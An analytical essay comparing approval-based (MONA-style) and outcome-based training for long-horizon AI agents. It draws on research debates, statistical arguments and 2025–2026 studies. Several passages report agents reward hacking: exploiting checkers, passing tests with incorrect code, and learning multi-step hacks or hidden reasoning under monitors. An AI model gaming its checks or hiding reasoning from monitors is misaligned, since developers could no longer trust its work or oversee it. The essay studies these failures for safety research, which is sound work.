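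Approval-based supervision allows this adaptation because the overseer sees what has happened before judging the next step. An overseer who understands the value of keeping options open could approve both tests. The rival gains an advantage if it adapts faster or is better at finding flexible plans. If an error grows fivefold at each step, as in the earlier example, an overseer who could correct it only every third step would let it grow 125-fold between corrections.

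Long-range planning can still help when individual outcomes are unpredictable, because even a small advantage in ranking actions can add up. Over 1,000 independent choices between two equally common outcomes, an agent that is right 55% of the time will make about 50 more correct choices than an overseer who guesses. In a market or a war, a slight advantage over an opponent may be enough to win.

Even a small advantage from long-horizon training could decide which systems developers use. One commenter imagined that such training might make AI only mildly more powerful, as if it had 50% more computing power, and thought this could be enough for almost everyone to adopt the method.

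## Approval compared with outcome-based training for long tasks

Developers will choose between approval and outcome-based training mostly by which produces the more capable agent. Outcome-based training can find strategies that nobody foresaw, but the results of long tasks arrive late, and luck makes them hard to interpret. In approval-based training, an overseer can score each action immediately, but the agent learns the overseer's mistakes. AI assistance can make approval competitive when improving the overseer's forecasts is easier than collecting more results.

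### Strategies that nobody foresaw

Experts mistook AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol for a blunder. Approval-based training would have discouraged the move, but a program can learn such a move from the results of games even if no one understands it.

With a better adviser, the overseer might have approved the move. But an adviser as strong as AlphaGo would itself have learned from the results of games, so the discovery would still have come from outcome-based training, and the overseer would only have passed it on to the system being trained.

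Farquhar and colleagues point out that the move was very good because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward might be wrong, people can't always tell whether a high-scoring strategy that makes no sense to anyone is a discovery or a hack. An agent trained on approval will rarely learn either kind of strategy.

### Who has to make the prediction

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training requires the overseer to predict the effects of the agent's actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning the overseer only has to recognise a good result, and training reinforces the actions that led to it. An overseer who scores actions before seeing their results has to understand every mechanism the agent is supposed to learn, and so may need to be much more intelligent than the agent. Ngo thought this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.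 It is also easier to judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction than from the draft.

Ngo doubted that the safety benefits would justify this cost. Suppose the overseer gives approval $M(s,a)$ to action $a$ in situation $s$. One can then define a reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is any action available there, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An agent that maximises the total of $R$ over the whole task will choose the same actions as a myopic agent that maximises $M$ at each step. Myopic training therefore does not make behaviour safe by itself. Any safety benefit has to come from how the overseer sets the approval.

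He also argued that an overseer with enough foresight to train a competitive agent would be open to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If they imagine it in enough detail to judge the novel, the propaganda may persuade them. A vaguer prediction would be safer, but it would not be enough to judge work that depends on details, such as choosing bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it.

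Rohin Shah replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects in any case, because nobody can wait 100 years to score one action. He did not want to leave it to an agent that people could not trust to choose what they consider good. His main argument was that a small mistake in a reward can make a disastrous plan the best one available, which a small mistake in approval is unlikely to do. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Shah thought that a person scoring its actions would not have approved of the circling.

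On Ngo's equation, Shah pointed out that approval already shows the agent which action deserves credit. Converting approval into a reward discards this information, so the agent has to work it out again.

Shah also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent. The overseer could be a slow combination of people and AI systems, and the agent could be a fast system that learns to match the overseer's judgement. Such an agent could outperform any individual person. But Shah accepted that myopic training would have little or no advantage for an agent more capable than its overseer.

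Ngo's objection is strongest when results arrive quickly, because the overseer forgoes information that would have been easy to get. It is much weaker for slow tasks. Ngo accepted that agents whose plans span years or decades would need feedback based partly on predictions, whatever the training method.

### The performance cost of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA could produce superhuman agents, but that "almost by definition" its agents will earn less reward than ordinarily trained ones. Lower reward means worse work only if the reward measures the right thing. In their test-writing experiment, the MONA agents earned less reward but wrote better programs.

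They do not recommend MONA for current systems. In early 2025, they considered agents too weak, and the stakes of their use too low, to justify MONA's drawbacks. They would first improve monitoring and fix the hacks it found. They make an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. They warn that training against a weak monitor leaves the hacks that are hardest to detect, as a weak antibiotic leaves the most resistant bacteria alive.

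This advice is nearly two years old. Agents have since become much more capable and work on much longer tasks, so the argument for waiting has weakened.

### How many results it takes to learn

Outcome-based training has its own difficulties with distant effects. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time after action A and 52% of the time after action B. A standard statistical test, with a 5% two-sided significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, needs the following number of trials of each action:

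$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.52\times0.48)}{(0.52-0.50)^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

Now suppose an overseer estimates both success rates in advance, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The error in the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{2}$, or about 7.1 points. The overseer therefore ranks B above A with probability $\Phi(2/7.1)$, or 61%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If AI assistance halves the errors, the probability rises to 71%.

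A forecast can be valued in trials. After $n$ trials of an action that succeeds about half the time, the observed success rate has a standard error of about $50/\sqrt{n}$ points. A forecast whose error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points is therefore about as informative as

$$\left(\frac{50}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

trials of each action. The unaided overseer's judgement is worth about 100 trials and the assisted overseer's about 400. If a trial takes a minute, the developer can simply run 400 of them. If it takes a year and costs a million dollars, the assistance is extremely valuable.

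The figure of 9,800 overstates what training needs, because training moves gradually towards whichever action has worked better so far, without requiring statistical significance. It can also learn from similar actions in other tasks. After 9,800 trials of each action, B would be ahead 99.7% of the time.

Long chains of actions make the problem harder. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models a process in which each step blurs the evidence about earlier ones, so that only a fraction $\eta$ of it survives. Emadi's figures fit a simple formula for the number of steps over which $n$ final results can still show whether an early step was good:

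$$H = \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

Here $\Delta^2$ measures how strong the evidence would be with no steps in between. With 10,000 results, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.85$, the horizon is about 47 steps. Doubling the number of results adds only about four steps. Outcome-based training can therefore have its own horizon, which grows logarithmically with the number of results, just as the horizon of a chaotic forecast grows logarithmically with precision.

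Repeated attempts from the same point help less than the same number of independent attempts would, because their results tend to be alike. If the correlation between results is 0.1, Emadi's limit implies that any number of repeated attempts is worth at most ten independent ones.

However, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step-by-step feedback by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the task. Their proof assumes that the data cover the relevant situations well. In Emadi's model, the amount of data needed for that coverage grows exponentially with length. Which result applies to a real agent depends on how much of the task its training attempts explore.

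Waiting for outcomes also slows training, and running trials in parallel only partly helps because each round needs results from the agent as updated in the previous round. A hundred rounds take about four days if each result takes an hour, but 25 years if each takes three months.

### Errors that average away and errors that stay

Outcome-based training has the advantage that chance errors average out. Going from 100 trials to 10,000 reduces the standard error from 5 points to 0.5. An overseer's systematic errors remain however long training lasts, so an overseer who consistently ranks A above B by mistake will teach the agent to choose A.

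In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors in automatic checkers mostly slow learning, while errors that an agent can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

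But these were all checks on finished answers, so outcome-based training has systematic errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that found incorrect code changes that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. More trials do not correct a bad test, just as more questions do not correct a mistaken overseer. Outcome-based training has the advantage only when the developer measures the result they want.

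### Long tasks with quick checks

A task can take many steps but little calendar time. A software agent may read files, edit code and run programs hundreds of times, yet automated tests can check the finished work soon afterwards. Most recent progress in training agents for long tasks comes from tasks of this kind.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on a family of models, describes rounds of training in which a model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts per round. The average attempt contained roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Training then made the better attempts in each group of 16 more likely. One round included more attempts than the 19,600 needed to compare A and B, although those attempts were spread across many tasks.

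Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6 at a cost of $2.6 million, and the smaller model's score from 48.7 to 65.7 at a cost of $0.9 million. Outcome-based training works on tasks with many steps when developers can afford attempts on this scale.

Xiaomi supplements test results with an AI grader that compares the attempts within a group, so that a clean, efficient solution can receive a higher reward than a clumsy one that passes the same tests. The agent learns nothing from test results when every attempt in a group passes or every attempt fails, and Xiaomi filters out those groups. If an agent solves a task only 1% of the time, 85% of its groups of 16 attempts will contain no successful attempts.

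Some research tasks take longer to check because experiments need time to run. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent trained on PaperBench, a benchmark of research tasks, with an AI judge scoring the work against written criteria. Its performance improved steadily, and versions trained over longer horizons did better. During one task, the agent acted quickly while reading and coding, then slowed when it had to wait for experiments. If each experiment took six months, the same training would be impractical, even if the number of steps stayed the same.

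### What reward hacking costs developers

Very long tasks give agents many opportunities to cheat. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) tested leading agents on 20 tasks in software and related fields, and attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens. The agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of attempts, they tried to exploit the environment or the checker instead of doing the work as intended.

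*SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' scores on public and private tests as the agents repeatedly improved a program. The gap widened with the number of improvement steps. Asking the agents to reflect on their work did not consistently reduce it.

Developers therefore have to spend money on defences. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that software tests usually check only the final state of the code, so they can't show whether an agent solved the problem legitimately. The developers it describes removed several sources of leaked information, cut off network access where the task did not need it, and monitored the agent's behaviour during training. Repairing bad tests is also hard. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the replacement tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

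No developer seems to have published the total cost. Xiaomi spent about $330,000, or 12.7% of the larger model's reinforcement learning budget, on grading, but much of that went toward distinguishing good solutions from mediocre ones. These expenses have evidently not made developers give up outcome-based training.

Approval would also take a lot of compute. If each of Xiaomi's 25,000 attempts had 50 steps, an overseer would have to make 1.25 million judgements per round. At 10,000 tokens of AI advice per judgement, the advice would take 12.5 billion tokens, roughly three to five times as many as the attempts use.

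### Step rewards and outcomes at equal compute

The fairest comparison would give approval and outcome-based training the same amount of compute and judge both by a trustworthy final test. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for pure approval on realistic long tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, where they trained the same 14-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

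| Training signal | GPU-hours | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 188 | 36.4% |
| Final outcome only, trained for longer | 321 | 36.7% |
| Final outcome plus a score for steps | 233 | 39.1% |
| Final outcome plus replayed alternatives | 321 | 41.7% |

Training for longer on outcomes alone barely improved results. The model whose steps an AI system also scored against written criteria did better with less computation. This suggests that scoring steps can use computation more efficiently than running more attempts, at least for a model of this size.

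The best method in the table revisits up to four points in an attempt. At each one, it restores the software to its earlier state, tries another action and lets the agent finish the task again. The original action's credit is the difference between the two final results. Because this method learns from the actual effects of actions, it gives the agent the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. It also needs a task that the developer can rewind without using many resources. In a smaller test, its advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues quadrupled the resources needed for the replays.

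Other experiments also favour adding step rewards. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent did better with step rewards than with outcome rewards alone. Without step rewards, it stopped improving after about 200 rounds as its behaviour became less varied. *RLVP* (2026) trained a small model on software repairs it almost never completed. The model learned nothing from outcome rewards because every attempt failed. Step rewards increased the number of productive actions it took, but it still did not learn to solve the tasks.

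*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) showed an advantage of judging steps in mathematics. It used two kinds of reward model to pick the best of 500 solutions to each problem, and the one trained on feedback about individual steps chose better. But that feedback took 800,000 human labels, according to *The Horizon Gap*. The labellers also did not have to predict distant effects, because a step in a proof is either valid or invalid when the overseer reads it.

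An experiment in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) comes closer to approval by an AI overseer. An agent learned to play a spacecraft-landing game from an AI judge's comparisons of its steps. The judge favored landing on the left, which the game's usual reward ignored. Before training, the judge had picked the left landing in 98% of left-versus-right pairs, but the first agents crashed every time. Almost every attempt early in training ends in a crash, and nobody had tested whether the judge could tell which of two crashes was worse.

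After the researchers improved the descriptions that the judge read, agents learned to choose the left side almost every time, a goal that the usual reward had missed. But the judge did a poor job of teaching them to land, and they landed 27% of the time, compared with 92% under perfect comparisons.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) presents a method for predicting a coding agent's success partway through a task. The method can rank attempts that have taken the same number of steps, but its scores are not comparable between different points in one attempt, so it does not work as a general step reward. This limitation would matter less under MONA if the overseer only compared alternative actions at the same point.

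### Combining approval with outcomes

Most of these experiments used mixed training, in which the agent learns from both step rewards and the final result. *Orchard* (2026) combines software tests with an AI judge that scores how the agent works, such as whether it reproduced a bug before fixing it. The judge's scores depend as little as possible on whether the tests passed, which helps distinguish a robust repair from a lucky one.

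The two signals can conflict. Yang, Gan and colleagues warn in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) that detailed guidance on steps can compete with the outcome reward unless training aligns them. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that step rewards are certain to preserve the best behaviour only if the actions that maximise their total also maximise the final outcome. For example, an agent given a small reward for each test it runs might keep running tests and never finish the program.

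Potential-based shaping avoids this conflict by rewarding changes in estimated progress. Suppose an AI-assisted overseer forecasts a 40% chance of success before an action and 55% after it. The agent gains 15 points, which it loses if the forecast later falls back to 40%. Without discounting, the rewards over the whole task add up to the last forecast minus the first. If the last forecast is always the same, these rewards can't change which plan is best, and that still depends on the final outcomes. The agent learns faster when the forecasts are good and more slowly when they are bad.

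This is an attractive way to use AI forecasts when the outcome measure is reliable. Mistakes in the forecasts no longer change the goal, so the developer does not have to trust the overseer completely. For the same reason, the overseer can't stop the agent from learning a hack that the outcome measure rewards.

Mixed training generally lacks MONA's main protection if it still credits earlier actions with later rewards. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the ordinarily trained agents received the same step rewards as the MONA agents but still learned multi-step hacks. The researchers conclude that developers who use a monitor's verdict as a reward should not train over the full horizon unless they are willing to accept hidden reasoning. Adding an AI judge to outcome-based training may therefore improve the agent's work without making the agent much safer.

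### When assistance makes approval competitive

Whether assistance closes the performance gap depends on what limits the overseer and how much it costs to observe results.

| What limits the overseer | Results are cheap to observe | Results are costly to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Usually not competitive. When an agent fixes a bug, assistance improves the overseer's judgement, but repeated attempts can teach the agent things that no adviser knows. | Probably competitive. When an agent chooses a software design that must last for years, advisers can supply missing skill, while outcome-based training gets few results and gets them late. |
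| Intrinsic unpredictability | Not competitive. When an agent words an advertisement, no adviser can foresee a tiny difference in response, but thousands of trials can measure it. | Roughly equal, but not because of assistance. When an agent picks a strategy for a market ten years away, neither method can learn much about the distant effects. |

The first case has an important exception when agents can cheat the check. Training on easily obtained results may then quickly teach them to cheat, and agents trained on approval can produce better work despite earning less reward.

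In the advertising case, the overseer could run trials first and base approval on their average results. This would make approval competitive again, but the overseer would then also be learning from outcomes and would have to guard against the same faulty measurements.

AI assistance has the best opportunity to help overseers with long-lasting software designs because results are lacking, but this also leaves developers with little evidence for training and checking the AI advisers. Approval-based training could therefore do as well as outcome-based training on these designs and still perform poorly.

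When an overseer lacks information, which method has the advantage depends on how the missing fact can be learned. If a research agent can find it, assistance helps the overseer as it does when the overseer lacks skill. If the only way to learn it is to try the action, outcome-based training has the advantage wherever trials take few resources.

Many real tasks belong in more than one cell. A software agent's code can pass its tests today and become hard to maintain in three years. A developer could use test results to assess whether the code works now and an assisted overseer's judgement to assess how maintainable it will be. The agent would still have an incentive to cheat the tests, but it could also learn about effects that the tests don't measure.

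### Pressure to adopt what performs better

Developers under competitive pressure will probably adopt whichever method scores higher. Their tests can unfairly favour outcome-based training, because an agent trained to maximise a test score should be expected to do well on that test. To see the real difference between the methods, developers need a trustworthy evaluation that was not used in training.

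A developer may also fail to recognise harm from long-range optimisation. One of MONA's inventors gives the example of a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because this makes its programs faster. When the programs later fail, the developer may attribute the failures to the difficulty of anticipating everything. It would discover the cause only if it also trained an agent with MONA and found fewer bugs in that agent's code. The same researcher warns that developers who wait for serious problems before trying MONA will get poor results at first, because giving useful approval takes practice.

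Developers face less pressure to train on final results when tasks are slow, since their rivals cannot get those results quickly either. But rivals are unlikely to wait for final results when they could train on a faster proxy. For example, a company that wants to maximise its value in five years could train its agent on next month's revenue, which it can measure quickly and easily.

Suppose that next month's revenue, even measured perfectly, correctly predicts which of two strategies will have the higher five-year value only 60% of the time, so more trials can't raise that figure. An AI-assisted overseer who does so 71% of the time would teach the agent better long-term choices. The company might not find this out for five years, and until then the agent trained on monthly revenue would probably look more successful.
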